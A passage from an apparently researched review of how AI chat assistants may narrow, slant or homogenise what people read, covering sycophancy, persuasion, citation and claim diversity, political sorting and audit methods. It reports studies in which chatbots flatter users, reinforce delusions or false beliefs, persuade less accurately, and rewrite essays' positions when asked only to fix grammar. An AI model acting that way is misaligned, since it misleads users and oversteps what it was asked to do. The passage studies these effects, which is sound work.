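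Participants also became more confident in their decisions after talking to the ordinary chatbot, even as their choices became more moderate. A researcher who measured only confidence would therefore have concluded that the chatbot entrenched people, the opposite of what their choices alone would suggest.

Few of these decisions resemble a political argument. Most people have no settled view on how much to pay for a hint about a coin toss, and neither do political parties. On the four political issues that Rathje and colleagues tested, the ordinary chatbot did not significantly change how extreme people's views were. Together, the two experiments suggest that ordinary chatbots moderate people's judgments on unfamiliar questions and have little effect on familiar partisan ones. But both experiments compared talking to a chatbot with not discussing the matter at all. Someone who asks an assistant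 instead of reading a good newspaper may still end up with a narrower view.

People can also become more confident without learning anything. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) used a version of a classic puzzle in which people try to work out the rule behind a set of numbers. In the original, someone who sees 2, 4, 6 may guess that the numbers must go up by two. Seeing 8, 10, 12 will make them more confident, but those numbers fit "any rising numbers" equally well. Only an example that breaks their guess, such as 3, 7, 20, would help them find that broader rule.

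People who worked with an unmodified GPT model became 5.4 points more confident on average between the first and third rounds. The model's effects were indistinguishable from those of a chatbot that the researchers had told to supply confirming examples. People who instead saw random examples of the true rule encountered numbers that contradicted their guess. The puzzle has a correct answer and is not political, so the experiment is weak evidence about opinions on tariffs, but it shows how an assistant could reinforce a belief using only true statements.

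Sycophancy has had clearer effects in personal disputes. Cheng and colleagues found that participants preferred agreeable answers, and that these answers left them more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. But the study compared these answers with those of a chatbot that did not take the user's side. As Conlon and Schwardmann note, this doesn't show what people would have thought without any AI, so part of the difference may come from the other chatbot changing people's minds.

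### Using what a chatbot knows to persuade

An assistant could also use information about Dale to argue him out of supporting tariffs. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how much such information helps. In three experiments with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, language models argued for assigned positions on hundreds of political issues. Only some models had information about the person they were talking to. All the models were trying to persuade, so the difference between the two groups measures the effect of personalisation alone.

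Personalisation added less than one percentage point to the change in people's attitudes. Training and instructing models to be persuasive had a much larger effect. The most persuasive models filled their messages with information, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

In these experiments, the researchers decided which side the model argued for, and personalisation affected only how it argued. In a filter bubble, tailoring determines which side's arguments the user gets, so these results don't show that tailoring hardly matters. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of side could matter a good deal, because much of the persuasion came from the information in the conversation, as in Rathje and colleagues' third experiment.

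Models can also change opinions without being asked to persuade. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,912 people about two little-known historical events, the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968. People who read GPT-4o's ordinary summaries expressed slightly more liberal opinions about the events than people who read the Wikipedia entries, and here too the slant was the same for every reader.

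Other participants read summaries that the researchers had told the model to slant. Liberal summaries changed the opinions of readers of every political leaning, but conservative ones had a significant effect only on conservatives. A model that tailored its answers would give conservatives the conservative summaries, which reinforced their views in this study. The effects were small, and most readers probably had no prior opinion about either event.

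### Whether the feed results predict the chatbot results

The null results for feeds are poor evidence that conversations will have no effect. In the Meta experiments, political posts appeared among everything else on Facebook, and users could scroll past them. In a chatbot experiment, participants spend several minutes on one issue, and the chatbot answers the points they raise. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations changed attitudes 41 to 52 per cent more than a single persuasive message written by the same model. In one experiment, roughly 40 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

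For the same reason, the chatbot experiments may exaggerate the effects of ordinary use. Researchers recruited people to discuss gun control, and many of the chatbots were instructed to agree or persuade. Conlon and Schwardmann compared their chatbots with 54 other models and found that the ordinary one was about average in sycophancy, while the one with extra instructions was far more sycophantic than existing models. Nobody has tested whether a slant as small as the one in the Princeton audit affects opinions.

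The present evidence therefore supports the sceptics about ordinary chatbots, since a short conversation with one doesn't make partisans measurably more extreme. It gives less support to any claim that people rarely change their minds about politics whatever they read. Attitudes moved in several of these experiments, usually by a few points on a 100-point scale, and they moved towards the middle as well as away from it. This gives some support to the hope that assistants will moderate opinion, but the chatbots that made partisans less extreme were instructed to challenge them, and the same people rated those chatbots as biased.

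The experiment on X suggests that testing an assistant by switching personalisation off can miss effects it has already had. Dale may have adopted an argument or a favourite news source that his assistant suggested months ago, and he will keep it after memory is switched off. Party loyalty and affective polarisation are also poor outcomes to rely on, because they barely changed on X even though opinions about Trump and Ukraine shifted.

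The longest of the feed experiments lasted about three months, and most of the chatbot experiments lasted minutes. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, another German researcher quoted by heise online, said that measuring the long-term effects of feeds would take much larger field experiments. For assistants, an equivalent experiment would give some people tailored answers and others untailored ones for a year or more. Without one, researchers can't tell whether Dale still supports tariffs at 70 because he has weighed the arguments or because his assistant has stopped showing him new ones.

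## Do assistants make what different people read more alike?

Ruth and Dale probably read different newspapers and follow different people online. If both now ask ChatGPT about tariffs and get nearly the same answer, they have more reading in common than before, as Matthews hopes and Peterson fears. Each might still see more viewpoints than before, or fewer, because two people can read more of the same things without either reading a narrower range. Most of the evidence comes from comparing what assistants write, since few researchers have recorded what people read.

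### The sources assistants cite

In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sent 11,000 real search queries to several systems, including ordinary Google search, Google's AI Overviews (the summaries shown with its search results) and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with web search. The queries came from a collection Google made in about 2018, with 1,000 on each of 11 topics, such as music, religion and politics.

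| | Google search | AI Overviews | GPT-4o-mini with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries for which it cited Wikipedia | 81% | 28% | 49% |
| Citations that went to reference sites | about 10% | about 10% | 27% |
| Citations that went to social media and forums | 13.4% | 8.5% | 0.1% |

The researchers also compared each system's 100 most-cited sites. Of all the sites on either Google list, 68 per cent were on both. The overlap between GPT-4o-mini's list and each Google list was only about a quarter. Ruth and Dale would get similar sources if they used the same system, but somewhat different ones if she used Google and he used ChatGPT. Huang and colleagues call this an "answer bubble". It differs from a filter bubble because the difference is between products, and the study did not measure personalisation or political slant. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) reports similarly low overlap between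 Google and four AI systems on 1,000 consumer questions, such as which smartphones are most reliable.

A list of citations can look more varied than the answer above it. Huang and colleagues split a sample of answers into single factual statements and estimated how well each cited page supported them. Wikipedia contributed more than the average source. In AI Overviews, social media and forums contributed 22 percentage points less, so an answer that cited Reddit might contain very little from Reddit. The systems that searched the web also used 40 to 60 per cent fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", than GPT-4o-mini did without search, which may lead readers to think the matter is settled.

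*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) covers politics more directly, with 712 queries on politics, health and the environment. It measures how concentrated citations are with the Gini index, which is 0 if every cited site gets the same number of citations and close to 1 if a few sites get nearly all of them. ChatGPT's citations were the most concentrated, at 0.65, and Microsoft Copilot's the least, at 0.49. Earlier audits found that ordinary Google search also returned mostly the same large outlets, so this concentration may not be new.

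Even two people with identical accounts can get different sources, though their answers may still be similar. *Ask Again* (2026) compares repeated answers to the same questions. When ChatGPT had run the same web search for both answers in a pair, it still cited different sets of sites in 64 per cent of pairs. The lists it gave as answers were almost as similar in those pairs as in pairs that cited the same sites (0.77 against 0.82, where 1 means identical).

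### Counting the claims a model makes

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, looked past the sources to what the answers claim. They tested 27 systems, released between late 2022 and 2025, on 155 topics ranging from nuclear weapons to historical events in 12 countries. Their method has four steps:

1. They ask each system about each topic in 200 ways, such as "write me an essay about democracy".
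2. A language model splits the responses into separate claims, about 70 million in all.
3. Software groups the claims by meaning. Two claims count as the same if each implies the other.
4. The researchers calculate how varied the groups are.

The last step uses a measure that ecologists apply to species:

diversity = e^(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

Here *p* is the share of all claims that fall into one group, and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose a model makes four distinct claims about tariffs. If each accounts for a quarter of what it says, its diversity is 4. If one accounts for 85 per cent and the others for 5 per cent each, its diversity is only 1.8, because readers mostly meet the one claim. (A model with many rare claims needs more sampling before they all turn up. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers cut each model's sample down to the same estimated completeness.)

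GPT-5 had the highest average score of the chatbots, at 2,621. Up to 40 pages from an ordinary Google search on the same topics scored 3,110. Search therefore scored 18.7 per cent higher than GPT-5, and GPT-5 scored about 16 per cent lower than search. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026) uses the first figure when it describes the best chatbot as trailing search by nearly 19 per cent. Wright and colleagues regard the gap as a minimum, because they could not reduce the search sample in the same way for every topic.

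More encouragingly, models' claims became more varied from one generation to the next in every family except Alibaba's Qwen, which is evidence against Peterson's fear of a steadily shrinking stock of ideas. Claims were also more varied when the researchers gave the models web pages to use. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones, possibly because they memorise more and so repeat the most common version.

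These scores describe the pool of claims that a whole population draws from. One person won't read 200 essays on democracy or 40 web pages, and a single chatbot answer might still contain more claims than the two links that person would have opened. A wide range of claims is also different from a wide range of viewpoints, since a model could state a thousand distinct facts about tariffs that all favour one side. One result does concern whose view the models give. For five of the eight countries that the researchers checked against Wikipedia, the models' claims matched the English pages significantly more than the pages in the local language.

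### Different models, similar answers

If every company's model gave much the same answer, it would hardly matter which one people used. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They measured similarity with software that turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with related meanings. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page, and models from DeepSeek and OpenAI used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

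Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores look high mainly because Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for responses to unrelated requests. Those score about 0.11, but any two texts on the same subject will be more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one likening time to a river and another likening it to a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them passed 0.8, the level the original paper treated as convergence. Responses in general passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, though less than the raw scores suggest. The current version of Jiang and colleagues' paper describes the unrelated pairs only as a reference for the scale.

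Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. In Schaeffer and colleagues' reanalysis, 90 per cent of the original models' responses likened time to a river, but people have made that comparison since Heraclitus. The team tried to collect human answers for comparison but abandoned them because it suspected that language models had written most of them.

Similarity scores are also a poor guide to political agreement, because essays for and against tariffs could score as highly similar. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compares political positions directly, using six chatbots and the issues of the 2026 Swedish election. The chatbots' output tended towards the positions of the Social Democrats, the country's largest party, though Grok's was equally close to those of the centre-right Moderates. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took similar positions to each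 other. GPT was more often neutral, and Grok differed on several questions about migration, crime and gender. Swedes who used different assistants would therefore have met a similar lean in most of them, but Grok users would have seen different positions from Claude users on some issues.

### What people write with an assistant

People also read what others have written with an assistant's help. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly chose 55 who could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked, and the other 45 wrote alone. About half of those with access let the model write much of the essay. These heavy users took a neutral position 68.9 per cent more often than the people who wrote alone, and their essays were much more alike in meaning. Heavy users found their essays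 less creative and less like their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them. People who used the model lightly, for instance to look something up, wrote essays that resembled those written without it.

The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how heavily to use the model. People with no firm opinion about money may be more likely both to let the model write for them and to end up neutral.

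A second test avoids this problem. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT, and then revised after comments from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave three models the same first drafts and comments. The students' revisions were small and went in various directions, while the models' were larger and moved the essays in a common direction, which the researchers describe as towards supporting self-driving cars. This sometimes happened even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. Claude Haiku changed one student's statement that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

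Heavy use made essays neutral in one test and favourable to a technology in the other. Both changes make the available opinions more alike, but they affect readers differently. A letters page full of neutral letters might give every reader both sides, though few of the writers would firmly believe either. If all the letters favoured self-driving cars, readers would miss the case against them.

### Why a blank user reveals only the default

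Most of these studies sent requests to a model with no user history attached. This made the models easier to compare, but it meant the studies measured a shared default, the answer people get before an assistant has any information about them. A model that would tailor every answer to a user's history could therefore get the same score as one that never would.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes an experiment to detect tailoring in six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Otherwise identical users reveal a randomly assigned political identity before asking a test question, and the experiment measures how differently each model treats them.

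The shared default comes partly from training. Gârbacea points out that companies collect judgements from a few thousand people and use them to train models that serve billions. In her example, 60 per cent of raters prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer carefully qualified ones. A model trained on the average becomes direct with everyone. The sycophancy that Shapira and colleagues traced to raters' preferences can become part of the default in the same way.

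### When people choose assistants by their politics

A shared default makes what people read more alike only if they use the same assistant or their assistants give similar answers. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) examines how Republicans and Democrats could end up using different assistants. It starts from an earlier experiment in which 1,884 Americans judged the output of four AI systems and then picked one to use, with payment for accurate answers. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok and less likely to pick Claude. The gap between the parties was about 10 percentage points in the first task and 20 in a later one, and 71 per cent of participants went back to a model they had preferred before.

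Törnberg and colleagues then asked what would happen if each company trained its model on its own users' ratings. They trained two copies of each model, one on feedback that was 90 per cent Democratic and the other on feedback that was 90 per cent Republican. They generated this feedback synthetically from Democrats' and Republicans' answers to Pew surveys. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies gave different answers 41 per cent of the time for a small Qwen model, 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-OSS and 12 per cent for a Mistral model. On average, the differences were always in the expected direction. With gentler training, the Qwen and Mistral copies differed on only 3 or 4 per cent of questions. Nobody outside the companies knows how commercial training compares with either the stronger or the gentler training.

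The last step was a simulation with 5,000 users and four models, on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). In each round, users tend to choose a model close to their own politics, and each model then moves according to this rule:

new position = old position + η × (audience's average − old position) − λ × old position

Here η is how quickly the model learns from its users and λ is how strongly its developer pulls it back to the centre. With η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, the values in the main simulation, a model that starts at 0 and has users who average 0.4 moves to 0.02 in the first round. If its audience never changed, it would settle at 0.33, where the two pulls cancel out. With λ = 0.05 it would settle at 0.2. But the audience does change, because a model that has moved right attracts more right-wing users, who pull it further right.

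In the simulation, small initial differences between the models grew into large and lasting ones. This depended on users caring a good deal about political fit, and the main version set that concern near the top of the range supported by the experiment with people. The models mostly stayed similar when each learned from all users' feedback. In a small training experiment, pooling feedback also cut disagreement between the two copies from 32 per cent of questions to 4 per cent.

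Tailoring could reduce the pressure on models to diverge politically. When Törnberg and colleagues trained models on balanced feedback labelled with each user's party, the Mistral model learned to give Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of new questions, but the Qwen model barely did. A company whose assistant behaved like the Mistral model could keep both audiences, but Democrats and Republicans using the same product would sometimes get different answers. The researchers trained each model only once in this test, so the difference between the two may be due to chance.

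Sorting between assistants is probably limited now, because so many people use the same one. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44 per cent of American adults say they ever use ChatGPT, against 8 per cent for Grok and 6 per cent for Claude. A market-research article, *The right tool for the right job*, reports that 29 per cent of Republicans and 26 per cent of Democrats use ChatGPT for research. Campaign professionals are more divided, but they have more reason than most people to care about an assistant's reputation. In a survey described in *The partisan divide in campaign AI use*, from the newsletter anchorchange, Democrats favoured Claude, Republicans favoured ChatGPT, and almost all Grok users were Republicans.

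More openly political assistants are also becoming available. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes new chatbots on conservative social media sites, though their performance was uneven. Of the seven chatbots Brookings tested with political quizzes, only Grok had clearly shifted along with politics in Washington.

### One model that learns from everybody

Pooled feedback keeps models similar, but it also raises the worry that their users' views will become more alike. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) contrast recommenders, which adapt to each user separately, with language models, which mostly learn from all their users at once. They suggest that such a model could draw a whole population into one echo chamber.

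The mechanism is double counting. Suppose Dale tells his assistant that tariffs saved the steel industry. The company trains its next model on many conversations like his, and Dale then gets the same claim back from the new model. He takes this as independent confirmation, although it came partly from him, and he repeats the claim with more confidence in conversations used to train the model after that.

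In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical version, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy evidence and from what the AI tells them. The group becomes locked into a false answer if

number of users × *a* × *b* > 1

where *a* is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief and *b* is the weight each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. This makes lock-in look almost inevitable for a product with millions of users, but the weights would probably not stay the same. Qiu and colleagues note that people trust each voice less as a group grows. If the AI gave each user a weight of one divided by the number of users, lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves.

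They also ran a simulation in which a language model played 100 people with opinions taken from Reddit, on questions such as whether population decline is good for the young. In each round, the simulated people consulted an authority, played by the same model, which had read all their opinions. On all four questions, their opinions converged near one end of the scale. Convergence therefore need not lead to the moderate, expert-led consensus that Williams expects. However, the simulated people received no new evidence, and their instructions fixed how much they trusted the authority.

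The evidence from real conversations is mixed. Qiu and colleagues used WildChat to measure the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what users typed. This variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards after each of three model updates, though not on every measure. Among the most active users, all six measures suggested a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Users may also have typed about fewer things because they had learned what the model was good for, without any change in their beliefs.

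The two simulations reach opposite results largely because Törnberg and colleagues gave users four models to choose from, each with its own audience, whereas Qiu and colleagues gave everybody a single authority. Both patterns could occur together, with people growing more alike within each assistant's audience while the audiences drift apart. Nobody has yet observed either feedback loop from start to finish in a commercial product.

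### A strong default with slight tailoring

An assistant can tailor its answers slightly to each user and still tell everyone much the same thing. In the Princeton audit, Democrats and Republicans got nearly the same answers from ChatGPT even with memory on.

The effect on each reader depends on where the default lies. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 per cent of ChatGPT's default answer on tariffs is in favour of them and 70 per cent is against, and that memory shifts this split by two points towards the user's view.

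| | For tariffs | Against tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Default answer | 30% | 70% |
| Dale's answer | 32% | 68% |
| Ruth's answer | 28% | 72% |

The two answers are only four points apart, but each is about 20 points from an even split, and nearly all of that imbalance comes from the default. Tailoring widens what Dale sees, because it brings Dale's answer slightly closer to balance, but it narrows what Ruth sees, because it takes Ruth's slightly further away. It would narrow what both see only if the default lay between their views, as an even split would.

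The effect also depends on what the assistant replaces. If Dale previously got his trade news from a union newsletter, this answer gives him far more of the case against tariffs than he was used to. If Ruth previously read three newspapers that disagreed, she now sees fewer views. In either case, their reading has more in common than before.

Bisbee and colleagues found that chatbots recommended very different news outlets to conservatives and liberals. So Ruth and Dale could get almost the same paragraph about tariffs, but different newspaper recommendations if they asked what to read next.

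## Which methods for studying recommenders work on chat assistants?

Most methods for studying recommenders can be adapted to chat assistants, but each relies on an assumption that changes when a system writes its own text. Researchers have to choose what to score in both cases, but a feed already comes in separate items. A researcher who scores what ChatGPT tells Ruth and Dale about tariffs may find little tailoring, while one who scores the newspapers it recommends to them may find a lot.

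### Diversity scores

Researchers can measure the diversity of recommendations with many different scores. A common one, intra-list distance, is the average difference between the items on a list. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) distinguishes such general-purpose scores from normative ones, which tie diversity to democratic aims. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) proposes five normative scores for news, including one that measures how much recommendations differ between users.

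Two standard formulas can tell apart the three rent-control cases (balanced, split and shared slant). Entropy measures how evenly content is spread over viewpoints:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of the content that supports one viewpoint, and the sum runs over all viewpoints. An even split between two viewpoints has an entropy of 1 bit, and content that supports only one has an entropy of 0. For a 90/10 mix, the two terms are 0.14 and 0.33, so the entropy is 0.47 bits.

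Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how different two readers' mixes are:

divergence = entropy of the two mixes averaged together − average of their separate entropies

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two readers' mixes is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 bit if they have nothing in common. If reader A's mix is 90/10 and reader B's is 10/90, their average is 50/50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each reader's own mix has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, and subtracting that from 1 gives a divergence of about 0.53 bits.

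| Case | Reader A | Reader B | Entropy for each reader | Divergence between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 | 0 |
| Split | 90/10 | 10/90 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Shared slant | 90/10 | 90/10 | 0.47 | 0 |

Separating all three cases takes both scores.

Both scores can mislead when the numbers are less extreme. Entropy is logarithmic, so doubling the number of equally common claims from four to eight raises the score only from 2 bits to 3. For this reason, Wright and colleagues raised *e* to the power of the entropy, which gives 4 and 8 again when the entropy is calculated with natural logarithms. Divergence shrinks much faster than the difference between two answers. If Dale's answer is 32 per cent in favour of tariffs and Ruth's is 28 per cent, the gap is a twentieth of the gap in the split, but the divergence is only 0.0014 bits, nearly 400 times smaller. Comparing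 the percentages directly is a better way to look for slight tailoring.

### Splitting an answer into parts

All these scores are calculated from shares. With an assistant's answer, someone has to divide up the text before calculating the shares, and the score depends on how they divide it.

Suppose Dale's answer cites one newspaper that supports tariffs and one that opposes them. It makes six claims in favour of tariffs and two against, and the two against take up only a tenth of its words. A researcher who counts sources will find an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit. Counting claims gives 0.81 bits, and counting words gives 0.47, the same as the 90/10 feed. Each count could suit some purpose, but only the word count picks up much of the slant by emphasis, which the Princeton audit suggests is typical of memory. Some newer scores for feeds account for an item's rank, and a researcher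 could similarly give more weight to an answer's opening.

Counting claims, as Wright and colleagues did, also requires deciding which ones mean the same thing. Embedding similarity, the kind of score that Jiang and colleagues used to compare whole responses, can miss contradictions between claims. For example, "tariffs saved jobs in steel" and "tariffs cost jobs in steel" are likely to score as similar because they have the same topic and nearly the same words. Wright and colleagues used embeddings only to shortlist claims that might match, then tested whether each implied the other.

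The software groups matching claims fairly well. In a check of claims it had left out of a group, about 14 per cent belonged in that group. Each such error makes one claim look like two, which inflates the measured diversity.

To compare models fairly, Wright and colleagues also had to estimate how much of each model's output its sample had missed. They based the estimate on the number of claims that appeared only once. If 300 out of 1,000 claims appear only once, the sample's coverage is about 70 per cent, so roughly three in ten further claims would be new.

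Even a complete list of the claims in an answer doesn't show which viewpoints are missing. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, 2026) define diversity as the range of valid answers, explanations and lines of reasoning that a model exposes to users. They found that leading models often kept returning to a small, familiar part of that range. To apply this definition to politics, researchers would need a list of what a full answer could include. They could, for example, ask supporters and opponents of tariffs for their best arguments, then count how many of each side's arguments an answer contains.

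### Language models as judges

Few teams can pay people to label thousands of claims by viewpoint, so researchers use language models instead. Human labels are not very reliable either. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had two research assistants and GPT-5 grade chatbot replies for behaviours such as flattery and pushback. The research assistants' grades correlated at only 0.41, and each agreed more with GPT-5 than with the other. GPT-5 may have been a good judge, or the task may have needed clearer categories and more training, as Kirgis and colleagues suggest.

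Model judges can also miss fine distinctions. For *AI Pandering*, GPT-4o classified the simulated users' politics from their opening messages. It was moderately accurate with five categories, where it mainly confused the populist with the mainstream conservative, and much more accurate with three.

A judge's slant matters less if researchers compare answers in pairs. If a judge rates every answer half a point too far to the right, the gap between Ruth's answer and Dale's stays the same. But a judge that scores loaded conservative terms as slanted and loaded liberal ones as neutral will distort the gap too. Using judges from two companies, as the Princeton team did, helps only if they don't share this bias. Researchers could test for it by rewriting an answer to favour the other party to the same degree and checking whether the score reverses.

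### Persona audits

A persona audit assumes that the invented users send the system roughly the signals that real users would, and that they differ only in the trait under study. A persona on YouTube needs only a list of videos to watch, but one on a chat assistant has to write messages. The wording of those messages both reveals the persona's politics and affects what a good answer would be, so answers can differ even if the assistant isn't tailoring them to the user's inferred views.

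The usual solution is to give the personas different histories and then have them ask the same question in the same words. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu did this with ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions.

Personas that hold whole conversations are harder to control. *AI Pandering* gave its simulated users an identity, values, a tone, a style of argument and positions on three topics, and instructed them to write messages like short social media posts and try to persuade the chatbot. The opening messages were consistent from run to run, but each persona then responded to the chatbot's latest message, so no two runs had quite the same history by the final questions. Averaging over 100 runs reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't show which part of the conversation changed the answer. A fixed script would keep the user's messages identical, though some would no longer fit the chatbot's replies.

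The bigger weakness is that personas talk about politics much more than most people do. Researchers could vary this by giving some personas one political remark in 50 messages and others five or 20. If tailoring appears only at 20, it probably affects few users.

### Replaying real histories

Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied YouTube with counterfactual bots, which start from real people's histories rather than invented personas. The method needs a history that a bot can replay and a rule for following the system's recommendations, such as always playing the next video.

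Neither carries over directly. People's messages to an assistant often respond to its last answer. If Dale once wrote "but what about the second point?", that message makes no sense to a bot whose answer had only one point. Assistants also have no close equivalent of the up-next video, because the user normally decides what to ask. (Some assistants suggest follow-up questions, and a bot could choose those.)

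A version for assistants could change what the system knows about the user and keep the questions the same:

1. Dale agrees to share his stored memories and past chats, and the researchers reproduce them in a new account as closely as the product allows.
2. They set up another account with no history, and a third with the history of somebody of similar age and occupation who opposes tariffs.
3. All three accounts ask the same political questions, many times each.
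4. The researchers compare the answers.

The account with no history shows what Dale's history adds. The third account shows how much of the difference comes from his politics, since an assistant might answer a steelworker differently whatever he thought of tariffs. Jain and colleagues used a simple form of this design when they compared explanations written with and without a student's chat history.

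This design should also take less time to run than the original. Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran 1,304 sequences of 120 videos each, which took more than 640,000 minutes of viewing. Unlike their design, this one measures only what the assistant writes, so it can't estimate how much of a person's narrow reading comes from their own choice of questions.

### Donated data and browser extensions

Researchers can also ask people to donate their records or install a browser extension. With a feed, these records show which posts appeared on the screen but not which ones the user read, and outsiders usually can't see what else the platform could have shown. A chat log is better in one way, because it contains the whole answer, most of which the user probably read. But there is no set of unseen answers to compare it with, because the assistant never wrote the versions it would have given other users.

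People also ask about different things in different words, which makes their logs hard to compare. An extension can send the same questions through everyone's account, as the Center for Information Technology Policy did. This makes the answers comparable but leaves out the user's own wording. Researchers could recover some of it by resending users' real political questions, on the same day, from an account with no history.

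Chat logs are more private than records of what somebody saw on Facebook, since they may include medical worries or complaints about a boss. The Princeton participants could read every answer and hide any part of it before sharing, and software removed sensitive information. These protections are necessary, but they may remove evidence of tailoring. If ChatGPT mentions Dale's union in its answer about tariffs, he might want to hide the sentence that most clearly shows tailoring. Volunteers may also differ from other users, as in any such study.

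### Switching personalisation off

The most direct test compares answers with personalisation on and off. Switching personalisation off may not remove all of it, because ChatGPT may still receive the user's name and approximate location. An account with no history and a name that reveals little about the user would allow a stricter comparison.

It also assumes that any difference comes from the switch. This is false for a chat assistant, because its answers to the same question vary anyway. Researchers therefore need to measure how much answers differ when the setting stays the same. Suppose they rate answers for slant and find that an answer with memory and one without it differ by 0.42 on average, while two answers without memory differ by 0.30. The 0.30 is chance variation, so only the remaining 0.12 is due to personalisation. A researcher who asked once in each setting might have reported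 an effect of 0.42, more than three times the correct figure. The Princeton team could make this correction because it repeated its questions.

The 0.12 is how much the gap widened, not how far memory moved the answers. When chance has already pushed an answer one way, a shift in the opposite direction narrows the gap. If chance variation follows a bell curve and memory moves every answer by the same amount in the same direction, a shift of about 0.35 would widen the average gap by 0.12. To measure the shift, researchers can count moves towards the user's party as positive and moves away as negative, then take the average, which largely cancels out chance variation.

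Small effects also require large samples. With one group of people using memory and another not, the standard formula is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect (80 per cent power). For an effect of 0.10, about the size of the shift in the Princeton audit, each group needs about 1,570 people.

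The numbers fall sharply if each person serves as their own control by asking the same questions in both settings. The formula becomes

people = 2 × (1 − *r*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

where *r* is the correlation between a person's answers with and without memory. If *r* is 0.9, about 157 people are enough in total. If it is 0.5, the study needs about 785. Princeton's 160 participants are therefore enough for an average effect of 0.10 only if the paired scores are very closely related. (Averaging over many questions helps, because it makes each person's score steadier.) An effect half the size needs four times as many people in either design, so a sample that can detect the average effect may be too small to show which users it comes from.

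### Developer interfaces and consumer products

In most audits, researchers send questions through an API, the connection that lets developers build a model into their own software, rather than through the app that people use. The API costs little and is easy to automate. The results apply to ordinary users only if the model behaves in much the same way in the app.

Kirgis and colleagues compared how GPT-4o and GPT-5 respond through the API and in ChatGPT. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user with delusions, conspiracy theories or pseudoscientific ideas. They ran half through the API, and research assistants copied the other half into ChatGPT by hand. OpenAI's documentation presented the API versions as a way to evaluate the models in ChatGPT, so the results should have been close.

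GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the ChatGPT app, and it referred the user to outside help one-fortieth as often. For GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and ChatGPT did worse than the API, so no single correction would turn API results into estimates for the app.

The API's behaviour also changed over time. On these prompts, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in August 2025, and the reverse in October under the same name. Someone who repeats an audit two months later and gets a different result may have tested a different model. Kirgis and colleagues' sample was small and did not cover tariffs or elections, but this problem applies to any audit.

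*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison of the app and API versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using nine standard tests of ability, social bias, sycophancy and factual reliability. The researchers sent the same questions to both versions within seconds of each other, using fresh browser sessions with memory off. The API versions scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher for accuracy and gave more consistent results. Adding publicly circulated system prompts or changing the model's settings did not reliably close the gap. The researchers had to match each app to the closest API model they could find, so differences between models may explain some of the gap.

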